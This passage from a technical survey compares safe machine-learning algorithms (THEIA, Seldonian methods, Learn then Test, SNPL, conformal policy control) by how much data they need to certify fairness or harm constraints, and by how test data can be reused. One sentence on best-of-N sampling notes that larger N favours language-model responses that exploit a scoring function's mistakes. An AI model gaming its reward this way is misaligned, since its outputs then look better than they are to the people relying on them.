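In the other 2025 study, Weber and colleagues measured how the solution rate of THEIA, the classification algorithm with the consistency proof, changes with the amount of data. They ran 500 trials at each size, put 60% of the records in the candidate data and 40% in the safety data, and used a t-test with δ = 0.1 for each constraint. The people in both datasets are real, but Weber and colleagues simulated how predictions affect their lives.

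The first task is to predict which young people in the US foster care system will have a full-time job after they leave it. The supposed effect is that someone whom the classifier expects to find a job is more likely to receive financial aid. Weber and colleagues gave each person a harm score, where lower is better:

R = −(α · Ŷ + (1 − α) · noise)

Ŷ is 1 if the classifier predicts a job and 0 otherwise. The noise is a random number that averages 2 for one racial group and 1 for the other. α, a setting between 0 and 1, determines how much the prediction matters. For each group, the new classifier's average harm must be no higher than the current classifier's. The noise has the same average under both classifiers, so the constraint requires the new classifier to predict a job at least as often as the current one does in each group.

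With α = 0.9 and a third constraint that accuracy be at least 75%, THEIA began to return classifiers at 3.1% of the available data and returned one in 90% of trials at 12.5%. A footnote in Weber and colleagues' paper gives the starting point as about 1.5% instead. These percentages are close to 1/64, 1/32 and 1/8, which suggests that they doubled the amount of data at each step. If so, the two reported starting points are one step apart, and the solution rate may have passed 90% anywhere between 6% and 12.5%. The axis in their plots ends somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 records, so 12.5% is roughly 1,250 to 12,500 young people.

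The setting α has a large effect on the data needed. Suppose the current classifier predicts a job for half of a group, chosen at random, and the new one does so for 60%. With α = 0.9, the margin is 0.09, and by the normal formula the group needs about 260 safety records for a 90% chance of passing. With α = 0.1, the margin is 0.01 and the noise is nine times as large, so the group needs about 59,000. With α = 0, predictions have no effect, so every classifier has a margin of zero and no amount of data helps. In the published results, THEIA likewise returned classifiers for every α above zero when it had enough data, but less often as α approached zero.

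The second task uses the financial records of 250,000 people who applied for loans. The classifier predicts who will miss a payment by more than 90 days, and its decisions have a simulated effect on the applicants' financial well-being. The constraints protect a younger and an older group. Weber and colleagues changed the link between decisions and their effects partway through, to imitate a change in society after the bank had collected its data. THEIA first returned classifiers with 0.1% of the data (about 250 applicants), and returned one in every trial with 0.4% (about 1,000).

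In both tasks, THEIA never returned a classifier that broke a constraint. Weber and colleagues compared it with nine alternatives:

- ordinary logistic regression
- five Seldonian classifiers, each constrained by a conventional definition of fairness
- two versions of Fairlearn, which builds a fairness rule into training but does not test the result with high confidence
- Fairness Constraints, another method of the same kind

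None of the nine ever met both constraints, but each enforced the fairness rule from its original paper and had no access to the constraint on harm. The comparison shows that conventional fairness rules do not prevent these effects. To show how much the safety test adds, Weber and colleagues would have needed to include a method that trains with the same constraint but skips the test.

The limit in these experiments is each group's average harm in the current classifier's records. This average is an estimate, but the test treats it as exact. A new classifier could therefore meet the limit and still do slightly more harm than the current one, especially in a small group.

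### The experiments of 2019

The 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues covers the widest range of tasks. One task uses simulated job applicants. Each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise, and average aptitude is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The algorithm fits a line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score. The two groups' average prediction errors must differ by at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05.

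In this task the constraint conflicts with accuracy. For a line with slope s, the gap is 2s − 2. Least squares converges to a slope of 2/3, which gives a gap of −0.67 that more data does not remove. A slope between 0.95 and 1.05 keeps the gap within the limit but raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to at least 0.91.

Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the applicants in the candidate data and ran 200 trials at each size. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials, while the version with the t-test needed around 10,000.

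The Hoeffding figure is close to the smallest the formula can give. Thomas and colleagues assume that scores and aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. If predictions do too, a prediction error can be anywhere from −6 to 6, and the difference between two errors can be anywhere from −12 to 12, a range of 24. With that range, Hoeffding's allowance falls to 0.1 only at about 106,000 pairs, each with one applicant from each group. That takes about 266,000 applicants, since a fifth of them are used for the search and the rest form pairs.

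For the t-test, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 1,900 applicants, far below the 10,000 the algorithm needed. The difference comes mostly from the search. With 1,900 applicants, the search has only about 190 pairs for choosing a line, and the line it chooses often has a true gap too far from zero to pass. A rough calculation that allows for this puts the 50% point at about 6,400 applicants.

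The search is also less cautious than it appears. The algorithm doubles the predicted allowance but calculates it from the number of safety records, while the test works with pairs and has only half as many values. The doubling, as printed, therefore amounts to a factor of about 1.4.

The 2017 preprint gave 1,500 applicants for the t-test version and 500,000 for the other, so the t-test version's data requirement rose almost sevenfold between the preprint and the journal. The settings must have changed, because in the 2019 set-up the allowance with 1,500 applicants would be about 0.113, too large for even a perfectly balanced line to pass.

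Least squares violated the constraint at nearly every dataset size. Thomas and colleagues also tried penalising the gap when fitting the line. To bring the average gap down to 0.1, they needed a penalty weight of about 4.9, which they found using far more data than a user would usually have. This method always returned a line, and with small datasets the line often broke the limit even when the weight was suitable.

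A second group of experiments uses the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. The regression version predicts their grade point average from nine entrance exams, and the gap in average error between men and women must be at most 0.05 grade points. Least squares, a neural network and a random forest all had gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 in favour of men. The Seldonian algorithm's gap was 0.03, and it returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. Each run trained on all but one of the students, so any two runs shared all but one of their training records, and the result is closer to one success than to 43,303 independent ones.

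The classification version predicts whether a student's grade average will be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues ran it under five definitions of fairness, one at a time, with δ = 0.05 and 250 trials at each data size. They plot the solution rates but don't state how much data any particular rate required, and they describe the amount of data as reasonable.

One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires that the shares of men and women predicted to do well differ by at most a chosen tolerance, here 15 percentage points. Suppose a classifier predicts that the same share of each group, about half, will do well. If the algorithm divides δ evenly among the four bounds it needs, it requires at least 220 students of each sex in the safety data with the t-test and at least 390 with Hoeffding's inequality. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would need nine times as many.

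The Seldonian classifiers stayed below the 5% error limit throughout. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each violated at least one of the five fairness definitions, and on small datasets they often returned unfair classifiers even under the definitions they were designed for.

The third task is the simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with its limit on low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues report that their algorithm could safely improve the policy with one to five months of data, or about 30 to 150 records of one simulated day each. They again plot the solution rate without giving its value at each size. Over 200 trials, none of the policies their algorithm returned made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned policies that did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

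Several design choices explain how so few records could be enough. The algorithm compares a small number of candidates that the user supplies, so it can test them all on the full dataset instead of setting some data aside. It also chooses between probability distributions over dosing rules, and each day follows one rule drawn from a distribution. The importance weight for a day is therefore a single ratio, whereas the usual method multiplies together a ratio for every decision. The method requires the patient's dosing rule to vary at random from day to day during data collection, so five months of records under a single fixed rule would not be enough.

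Metevier and colleagues adapted the approach to contextual bandits in 2019. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, published by Giguere and colleagues in 2022, addresses how to keep the guarantee when the make-up of the population changes. Chittepu and colleagues describe both methods as following the same sequence of splitting the data, choosing a candidate and testing it.

### The figures side by side

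The table also includes two experiments from earlier sections, the UMass tutorial's line-fitting problem and the simulation by Cho and colleagues.

| Study and task | Candidate / safety data | Test and δ | Constraints | Trials | Data at 50% solution rate | Data at 90% solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues, language model | unclear | t-test, 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 or fewer for training | 1,000 or fewer for training |
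| Weber and colleagues, foster care | 60 / 40 | t-test, 0.1 each | 3 | 500 | 12.5% of the data or less | 12.5% of the data |
| Weber and colleagues, loans | 60 / 40 | t-test, 0.1 each | at least 2 | 500 | about 1,000 or fewer | about 1,000 or fewer |
| Thomas and colleagues, job applicants | 20 / 80 | Hoeffding, 0.05 | 1 | 200 | about 300,000 | curve only |
| Thomas and colleagues, job applicants | 20 / 80 | t-test, 0.05 | 1 | 200 | about 10,000 | curve only |
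| Thomas and colleagues, student grades | not given | Hoeffding and t-test, 0.05 | 1 at a time | 250 | curve only | curve only |
| Thomas and colleagues, diabetes | no split | t-test | 1 | 200 | curve only | curve only |
| UMass, line fitting | 40 / 60 | t-test, 0.1 each | 2 | 1,000 | curve only | not reached at 65,536 |
| Cho and colleagues, simulation | 25 / 75 | normal approximation, 0.1 | 2 | 300 | about 1,000 | not tested |

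"Curve only" means that the study plots the solution rate but does not state in its text where the rate crosses that level. All the numbers come from the studies' text, not from measuring plots. The loan figures are percentages converted to numbers of people.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Margin, measured in standard deviations of a single record, explains most of the ranking. In the job applicant task, even a line with no gap has a margin of only 0.1. The difference between two applicants' errors has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the margin is at most 0.07 standard deviations. The best rules in the simulation by Cho and colleagues had a margin of about 0.1 standard deviations, and the language model had a margin of perhaps 2.

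The loan result implies a margin of at least a quarter of a standard deviation, if the two age groups were equal in size. With 1,000 applicants, THEIA had 400 in its safety data, so each group would have had 200, and passing both tests in all 500 trials would require a margin about that large. Because the data needed grow with 1/Δ², a task with a margin of 0.07 should need about 13 times as much data as one with a margin of 0.25. This is roughly the ratio between 10,000 applicants and 1,000, although the two experiments also used different splits and tolerances.

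The 100% rate suggests that the models passed with a comfortable margin. For a model on the edge of a constraint, the earlier formula gives a pass rate of about 84% per test with THEIA's split and inflation factor. The loan constraints therefore probably did not conflict much with accuracy, and Weber and colleagues found that THEIA was at least as accurate as the other methods on this task. The small buffer that THEIA adds to its search may also have raised the pass rate.

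The choice of bound matters almost as much. On the job applicant task, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the t-test cut the data needed by a factor of about 30, although the calculated minimums, 266,000 and 1,900, differ by a factor of 140. The actual saving was smaller because a better bound doesn't improve a poor choice of line. Nearly all the data go towards overcoming the allowance when the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, but with the t-test, the 20% of the data left for the search becomes a serious limit.

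The variance of each record depends on how the learner obtains it. Chittepu and colleagues needed no importance weights because a language model can write a new response to any prompt in the safety data, and a scoring model can grade it. THEIA needs them, but it makes only one decision per person, so the weights cannot multiply as they would over a long sequence of decisions. It also tends to reject classifiers that differ greatly from the old one, because their large weights widen the predicted interval.

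Subgroups reduce the data available for each test. If one of the age groups in the loan task had made up only a tenth of the applicants, its safety data would have included 40 people instead of 200. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier would need a margin of 0.4 standard deviations for that group, compared with 0.18 if the groups were the same size. Some of the fairness definitions in the student task also reduce the data. For example, a limit on the gap in false negative rates can be tested only on students who earned an average of 3.0 or more.

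### How well the figures carry over to other tasks

Researchers introducing an algorithm have an obvious reason to choose tasks on which it eventually returns a solution. Weber and colleagues chose α = 0.9 for their main results on the foster care task, so differences in harm between people come mainly from the classifier's prediction. Thomas and colleagues chose tolerances for the student task "for illustrative purposes", and one of these allows a measure that combines gaps in two error rates to reach 0.35. Their diabetes algorithm is practical mainly for a user who already has a few ideas for a better policy.

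Some choices in these studies do not favour the algorithms. In the job applicant task, accuracy conflicts directly with the constraint, and Weber and colleagues published results for the whole range of α, including values at which THEIA rarely returns a classifier. Still, none of these studies started from a user's own requirement and measured how often the algorithm could meet it. A clinic or a bank with a fixed limit may face a much smaller margin than any in the table.

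Trials that resample from one pool of real records also make results look steadier than they are. In the student experiments, Thomas and colleagues drew each training set from the same 43,303 students. Two training sets of 20,000 would share almost half their members, so the results vary less from trial to trial than they would with new students each time. The 30 language model runs also drew on a single pool.

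Most of the studies tried only one split for each task. In the simulation by Cho and colleagues, changing the split alone more than doubled the solution rate, so an algorithm tested with one split might need much less data with a better one. In the job applicant task, the candidate search had too little data, so giving it a larger share might have lowered the figure of 10,000.

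## Can the same data be used for choosing and testing?

Splitting the data is wasteful because each record is used only for choosing or only for testing. Using every record for both would bring back the multiple comparisons problem unless the learner corrects for it.

A learner can avoid some of this waste by testing a fixed list of models on all the data, by keeping the split but testing several candidates together, or by adding random noise to its choice so that no single record influences it much.

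### Testing a fixed list on all the data

Suppose the office has N filters that it obtained without using its labelled messages, for example by training them on older mail. If it tests each filter at δ/N instead of δ, the chance that at least one bad filter passes is at most δ, by Boole's inequality. This is the Bonferroni correction. The office can then use the same messages to choose among the filters that passed, for example by picking the one that catches the most spam. The diabetes algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses a similar method to avoid splitting its data.

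The cost of a longer list grows slowly, because Hoeffding's allowance depends on ln(N/δ). The table gives the number of legitimate messages that the 10% filter needs for a 90% chance of passing, with an error tolerance of 0.05 for the whole list:

| Filters on the list | Hoeffding formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,111 | 309 |
| 20 | 3,145 | 602 |
| 1,000 | 4,352 | 964 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,312 | 1,573 |

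With a 40/60 split, where 60% of the messages go to the safety test, 2,111 safety messages require 3,518 messages in total. By the Hoeffding formula, a list of up to about 65 filters therefore needs no more data than the split does, even if the split learner always picks the right candidate. The figures from the normal approximation are less trustworthy for long lists, because each test on a list of 1,000 must be right 99.995% of the time, and the approximation is poor for such rare errors.

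A list also prevents NSF caused by a poor choice of candidate. In the earlier example with a 10% filter and a 14.8% filter, the basic learner needed about 450,000 safety messages to bring its no-solution rate down to 1%. If the office tests both filters at 0.025, it gets NSF only when both fail, and by the normal formula it needs about 660 messages for a 1% rate. For any finite list that contains a model strictly inside the constraint, the no-solution rate tends to zero as the data grow, without the buffer that THEIA needs.

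The method doesn't extend to training a model from scratch. A model with 1,000 weights, each restricted to ten values, has 10^1000 possible settings. The Hoeffding formula requires about 490,000 messages, which an office might conceivably collect, but no computer could test every setting.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, therefore start with a model that someone has already trained. They use separate calibration data to choose a setting of it, such as the score above which the model reports a finding, and to certify that setting. The procedure has four steps:

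1. List the settings to consider before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which is small when the data would be surprising if the setting broke the limit.
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are at most δ/N, or apply another correction with the same overall guarantee.
4. Return any of the settings kept, or none if the list is empty.

The choice of p-value matters as much here as it does for a single model. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the Hoeffding p-value as exp(−2n(p − r)²) when the observed rate r is below the cap p. For a filter that hides 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages under a 15% cap, this is 0.0067, so the filter would pass on a list of seven but not on a list of eight. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a tighter bound that combines results by Hoeffding and Bentkus. With that bound, the p-value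 is about 0.0000056, and the same filter would pass on a list of about 9,000.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and a scoring function picks the one it rates highest. A larger N helps at first, but it also favours responses that exploit the scoring function's mistakes. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses N from a fixed list by computing lower bounds on the improvement for every value at once, using the same logged data. If no bound is positive, the method keeps N = 1, which is the original model. Importance sampling is manageable here because the weight on a logged response can't exceed N. The guarantee against harm is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for any real dataset.

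### Testing in a fixed order

The office can avoid the correction if it knows roughly which filters are safest. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed sequence testing, in which the user orders the settings in advance, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can return a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. That is a single test, so the chance of an error is at most δ however long the list is.

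Fixed sequence testing suits the filter with a strictness setting. The office starts with the most lenient setting and makes the filter stricter until a test fails. With 1,000 legitimate messages and δ = 0.1, the last setting to pass has an observed harm rate about 1.2 points below the cap. In the earlier worked example, that setting would catch about 17.6 points more spam than the current filter, compared with an average gain of 10.9 points from the 40/60 split. The office gets NSF only if the most lenient setting fails, which almost never happens when that setting's harm rate is well under the cap.

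Part of this gain comes from using the whole error tolerance. The office would return a filter that breaks the cap in about 10% of runs, the rate it agreed to, while the doubled allowance in the split version makes such errors much rarer. The Bonferroni correction also tends to leave much of the tolerance unused, because neighbouring settings make nearly the same mistakes. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, fixed sequence testing succeeded much more often than Bonferroni.

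The order has to be sensible as well as fixed. If the office started with the strictest setting, the first test would fail and the office would end up with no setting. When a model has several settings and no obvious order, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning the order from part of the data, which again requires splitting the data. Another option is to start at several points in the order and divide δ among them.

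### Several candidates after a split

Another approach keeps the split but gives the safety data more than one candidate to test. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, apply this to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The learner must show that the new cutoff is better than the current one. The method has five steps:

1. Put 20% of the data aside for choosing, and estimate each cutoff's improvement and its chance of passing the test.
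2. Start with the cutoff that is most likely to pass.
3. Go through the cutoffs with larger estimated improvements, starting with those whose results are most closely correlated with the first. Add each one if every predicted lower bound stays above zero.
4. Test the chosen cutoffs together on the other 80%.
5. Among those that pass, return the one with the largest estimated improvement on all the data. If none passes, keep the current cutoff.

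Testing similar candidates together takes less extra data than the Bonferroni correction suggests. Suppose the office tests two filters, one that hides 10% of legitimate mail and a stricter one that hides the same messages and others, 12% in all. Their results have a correlation of 0.9, so with a tolerance of 5% for the pair, the t-test's multiplier has to rise from 1.645 to only about 1.80. Bonferroni would raise it to 1.96. To keep a 90% chance of passing, the 10% filter would need about 11% more data with a multiplier of 1.80 and 23% more with Bonferroni's. The learner finds the multiplier by simulating 10,000 sets of results with the correlations it measured in the safety data.

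The paper also offers CSPI, a version that tests only one cutoff. It multiplies each cutoff's estimated improvement by its estimated chance of passing and picks the cutoff with the largest product. This replaces the yes-or-no check of whether a predicted bound is above zero, and its inflation factor κ, with a number that rises smoothly. The estimated chance is still too optimistic when the candidate data are few, because it treats their averages as exact. Cho and colleagues give this as a reason for testing several cutoffs.

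They compared both versions with the 2015 algorithm on simulated data and on data from a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people, where the task was to choose whom to assign to a publicly run counselling programme. At a tolerance of 5%, both versions passed the test more than twice as often as the 2015 algorithm with its t-test on two simulated problems, and 50% more often on the French data. In a third simulation, no cutoff was better than the current one. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain without a test gave a worse policy more than 80% of the time there, while every method with a test stayed within its tolerance.

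These results don't isolate the benefit of testing several candidates, since the single-cutoff version also doubled the pass rate. Much of the improvement probably came from a better estimator, which predicts each person's outcome with a regression model and uses the importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors. This lowers the variance of each record, which raises the margin measured in standard deviations. Cho and colleagues recommend the version with several cutoffs mainly when the score is only loosely related to who benefits.

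Other recent methods still test a single candidate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses one part of the data to learn a policy that can abstain for some people, replaces each abstention with the current policy's decision, and tests the result on the other part. Its error rate stayed at or below 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions.

### Choosing with added noise

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning), introduced by Cho and colleagues in 2025, uses every record both to choose a policy and to test it. It relies on an idea from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish results without revealing any one person's data. If random noise makes the choice almost independent of any single record, the choice can't closely fit chance patterns in the dataset, and a modest correction to the error tolerance is enough to keep the test valid.

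A selection method is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Cho and colleagues set ε = γ/√n, where n is the number of records and γ is a small constant. The learner then uses a corrected error tolerance

δ′ = (δ − s) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/s)/2))

where s is a small part of the tolerance, reserved for rare cases in which the choice depends on the data more than the exponential term allows. The learner can choose s to make δ′ as large as possible. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the best s is about 0.0013 and δ′ is about 0.081, so the correction costs very little. With γ = 0.5, the largest value that Cho and colleagues recommend, δ′ falls to about 0.035.

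The algorithm takes a fixed list of policies, a current policy, and a limit on how many policies it may shortlist:

1. Compute δ′.
2. Draw a random threshold centred on zero.
3. Go through the list. For each policy, compute a lower bound on how far it is inside each constraint, take the smallest, and add fresh random noise.
4. Shortlist the policy if its noisy bound is above the noisy threshold. Stop when the shortlist is full.
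5. Recompute the bounds for the shortlisted policies on the same data, without noise, at level δ′. The correction for multiple tests now covers only the shortlist.
6. Return the passing policy with the best estimated performance. If none passes, keep the current policy.

The saving comes from step 5. With 2,949 policies and two constraints, a Bonferroni correction has to cover 5,898 bounds, but with a shortlist of ten it has to cover only 20. In the version based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, the shortlist reduces the allowance by about 28%, even after the correction to δ. Without the shortlist, the learner would need about twice as much data to get the same reduction.

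### The text-message study

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a consumer technology company's randomised experiment with text-message notifications. They wanted a policy for choosing whom to message that would keep more users than the current policy without raising messaging costs by more than half. They used most of the experiment's roughly 1.2 million observations to build the 2,949 policies, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. They set δ = 0.1 and ran 300 trials at each data size, drawing observations from the 13,000 with replacement.

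With bounds that hold at every sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of runs at 12,000 observations. The Bonferroni correction and the three data splits, which used 25%, 50% and 75% of the data for choosing, each returned one in at most 34% of runs. SNPL's average improvement was 150% higher than the best of these alternatives, counting runs that kept the current policy as zero.

SNPL's lead was smaller with approximate bounds. At 1,000 observations, it returned a policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. By 4,000, testing the whole list with a Bonferroni correction gave a larger average improvement than SNPL, because the allowance was small enough for the Bonferroni method to choose freely among all the policies. Neither SNPL nor the Bonferroni method made errors at any sample size in the study, while the 75% split often did at small sizes.

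SNPL did worse on the simulated data from the earlier comparison of splits, where the constraints were easier to verify. With 2,500 rules and 1,000 people, it returned a new rule in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni method and 51% for the best split. With only 500 rules, SNPL returned one in 19% of runs and Bonferroni in 63%. SNPL only matched the worst of the three splits. Cho and colleagues say they designed SNPL for large sets of policies and small effects.

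Another possible explanation is that the noise is too large for the shortlist to favor better policies by much. The noise has to hide the effect of any one record on a policy's bound. By the paper's formulas, that effect is at least 8/n in the text-message study, where a coin toss decided who received which treatment. With γ = 0.1, a shortlist of ten and 12,000 observations, the noise in step 3 therefore has a typical size of at least 29. The bounds lie roughly between −1 and 1, because the method assumes outcomes between 0 and 1. A policy whose bound is better by 0.1 would be only about 0.2 percentage points more likely to make the shortlist.

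If the experiment followed the formulas as printed, the shortlist was close to a random draw. That would work well when many policies on the list are safe, as seems likely in the text-message study, where the company's other data had already shaped the list. It would work badly when few policies can pass, as in the simulation. A nearly random shortlist would also explain why SNPL beat the 25% split, even though the split's single test has a slightly smaller allowance than SNPL's ten. The split learner tests the best-performing policy that it predicts will pass, which tends to lie closer to a limit than a policy drawn nearly at random.

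A user could get most of this benefit without noise by picking ten policies at random and testing each at δ/10. Cho and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their study does not show how much the noisy selection itself contributes. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and would reach 0.1 only at about a billion observations.

### Conformal methods

Two methods from 2026 build on conformal prediction, the technique described earlier for putting intervals around predictions. Both start with trained models and use calibration data to decide how far to rely on them.

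*Conformal Policy Control* takes a safe policy π0, which must already meet the user's limit, and a policy π that someone has optimised for performance. It combines them by capping how much more often the new policy may take any action:

new probability ∝ min(π(a|x), β · π0(a|x))

As β increases, the policy moves from nearly the safe one to nearly the optimised one. Like fixed sequence testing, the method starts at the safe end and raises β step by step. At each value, it estimates the average loss from the safe policy's records, using importance weights and an allowance for the worst possible new case. It stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds the limit. It uses the same records to choose β and to support the guarantee.

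The guarantee covers only the expected loss. An expected harm rate of at most 15% would allow the office to get a filter with a 10% harm rate half the time and one with a 20% harm rate the other half. The bound also has an extra term that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. With a limit of 0.15 and losses between 0 and 1, an average change of 10% in β would add 8.5 percentage points to the bound. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to obtain, so the experiments use estimates.

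In one experiment, the researchers removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, with a limit on the share of remaining claims that could be false. A related method from the same paper kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test at every limit they tried, and often many more. The researchers attribute the difference to Learn then Test's high-probability guarantee.

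If the data don't support any change, Conformal Policy Control goes back to the safe policy. This is like returning NSF, but an office whose current filter already exceeds the cap has no safe policy to go back to. A learner with a safety test could still return NSF in that case.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, decide separately for each person. Their method limits the probability that a new person receives a treatment and is worse off than without it. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, it works as follows in a randomised experiment where half the people received the treatment:

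1. Train a model on separate data to score how favourable treatment looks for each person.
2. In the calibration data, mark as possibly harmed every treated person with a bad outcome and every untreated person with a good one. Nobody's outcome is known both with and without treatment, so the method can't identify actual harm.
3. Choose which calibration records to use, according to whether treated or untreated people give a sharper estimate of harm for someone with those characteristics.
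4. For a new person, count the possibly harmed people whose scores look at least as favourable. Add one, and divide by the number of calibration records plus one.
5. Treat the person only if the result is at most α, the largest harm rate the user allows.

With α = 0.05, the method can't treat anyone until it has at least 19 calibration records, because the smallest possible result with n records is 1/(n + 1). It therefore declines to act when data are scarce, but it decides this separately for each person and never rejects the whole policy.

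Like δ, the limit α is a share of all cases, so if α is 5% and the method treats 10% of people, up to half of the treated people could be harmed. The guarantee also averages over calibration datasets, so some datasets may produce rules that harm more than 5%. Jin and Egami proved that the guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, even if the scoring model is poor, as long as people in the experiment and new people come from the same population. Like Learn then Test, the method needs a separate sample for training, so someone starting with no model has to divide the data.

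## What can a user do after no solution is returned?

An office that gets NSF will usually want to run the learner again, perhaps with a different search or another random split. If it reruns the learner on the same safety data until a filter passes, the 5% limit on the chance of error no longer holds. Over k tries, that chance can rise to kδ, which is 25% after five tries.

Even this limit on the chance of error holds only if the office learns nothing from the safety data except that the earlier filters failed. If staff read the legitimate messages that a failed filter hid and adjust the next filter to let them through, testing it on the same data gives little evidence about how it will treat new mail, and the chance of error can approach 100%.

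Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who keeps updating a model and testing it on the same 100 records. The original model was already the best possible, so each of the 50 updates made it worse. The developer learned only whether each update passed a test with a 10% error rate. In 75% of runs, at least one bad update passed. By the end, the model's score for ranking cases correctly had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but its true score had fallen by 0.025 on average.

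### Testing again without breaking the guarantee

UMass advises using entirely new safety data after an NSF. This restores the 5% limit for the next run, even if the office has learned from the old data. The old safety messages can then be added to the candidate data, where staff may study them freely.

New data do not protect a whole series of runs, though. Five runs, each with new messages and a 5% tolerance, can still have a 23% chance of returning a bad filter, barely less than the 25% for reused messages. To keep the whole series at 5%, the office has to divide δ among the tries. The table shows the cost for the 10% filter under the normal formula:

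| Plan | Messages for a 90% chance of passing | Error limit for the series |
|---|---|---|
| One test at δ = 0.05 | 309 | 5% |
| Five tries on the same messages, each at 0.01 | 469 | 5% |
| Ten tries on the same messages, each at 0.005 | 536 | 5% |
| Five tries on new messages, each at 0.05 | 309 per try | 23% |
| Five tries on new messages, each at 0.01 | 469 per try | 5% |
| Confidence sequence, checked after every message | about 600 | 5% |

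The office has to divide δ before the first test. If it uses the full 5% on one test, none is left for another. An office that doesn't know how many tests it will need can use 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 0.05. The fifth test would then need about 650 messages.

When the filters are similar, a later test can be less strict. Feng and colleagues calculate each threshold from the correlation between the tests so far. If two filters' results have a correlation of 0.9 and the first failed at 0.025, the second needs a multiplier of about 1.70 instead of 1.96. But a similar filter will probably fail on the same messages for the same reasons.

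**Confidence sequences.** Often the office has more messages but no new filter to try. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, so the office can check after every message and stop at any time. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues compared the two in a simulation in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (2021). With repeated checks, the chance that the ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once started at 10% and rose quickly, while the sequence's never exceeded 10%.

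Their formula replaces the t-test's multiplier of about 1.645 with

√((1 + 1/(n·r²)) · (ln(n·r² + 1) + 2·ln(1/δ)))

where n is the number of messages so far and r is a constant that the user sets beforehand to make the interval tightest near the expected sample size. With r = 0.12, the multiplier at 600 messages is about 3.04. The 10% filter would pass within about 280 messages half the time and within about 600 messages nine times in ten. Dividing δ is cheaper if the office plans fewer than about 20 checks.

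This sequence, like the t-test, is only approximately valid. It also covers only one filter, so each new candidate needs its own share of δ. For records between 0 and 1, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) derives sequences from the observed variation. According to the paper, the sequences that shrink fastest in the long run tend to be wider at practical sample sizes.

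**The reusable holdout.** *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test many models on one held-out set, even when each model depends on earlier results. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are. Otherwise the analyst gets the held-out average with random noise added.

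This takes a lot of data for an office with a few filters to try. By one of their bounds, the 10% filter would need about 3,800 messages for a 90% chance of passing, even without counting the noise, compared with 2,111 for a single Hoeffding test. The noise on one answer would typically be about 0.8 percentage points. If the office wanted five answers, the noise on each would have to be about 4 points, nearly the whole margin. Feng and colleagues also conclude that methods based on added noise need test sets too large for many applications.

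Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which needs no noise. If the earlier steps could have produced any of m different outputs, the chance of error in the next step is at most m times larger. If an office sees only NSF and stops as soon as a filter passes, the earlier tries can have produced only one output, but if it sees each failed filter's harm rate, rounded to one of 100 values, there are 100 million possible outputs before the fifth try. By the Hoeffding formula, with a tolerance of 0.01 for each of five tries, the 10% filter then needs about 8,000 messages on the fifth try, compared with 2,685 if the office sees only NSF.

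### Daedalus, the 2015 algorithm for repeated runs

Thomas and colleagues built repeated testing into an algorithm called Daedalus, which keeps a list of policies that have passed the test. The list starts with the initial policy, and each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy on the list that looks best, and collect a fixed number of new trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the training data and the rest to the test data.
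3. Choose a candidate using the training data, and test it on all the test data.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test data. Otherwise keep the test data and start the next round.

When Daedalus returns no solution, it next tests a new candidate on the old test data plus some new trajectories. Each round on its own has at most a δ chance of adding a bad policy, but the chance over k rounds can be larger. The published paper limits it to 2δ, which cannot be right in general, because three independent rounds with a 5% chance of error each have a 14.3% chance of at least one error, more than 2δ = 10%. Thomas later corrected the limit to kδ, and his doctoral thesis has the correct form.

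The corrected limit on the error rate becomes weak when there are many small rounds. In the Mountain Car experiment, each round added 50 trajectories and the plot runs to 900, so there were about 18 rounds, which gives a limit of 90%. The measured error rate was below 0.6%.

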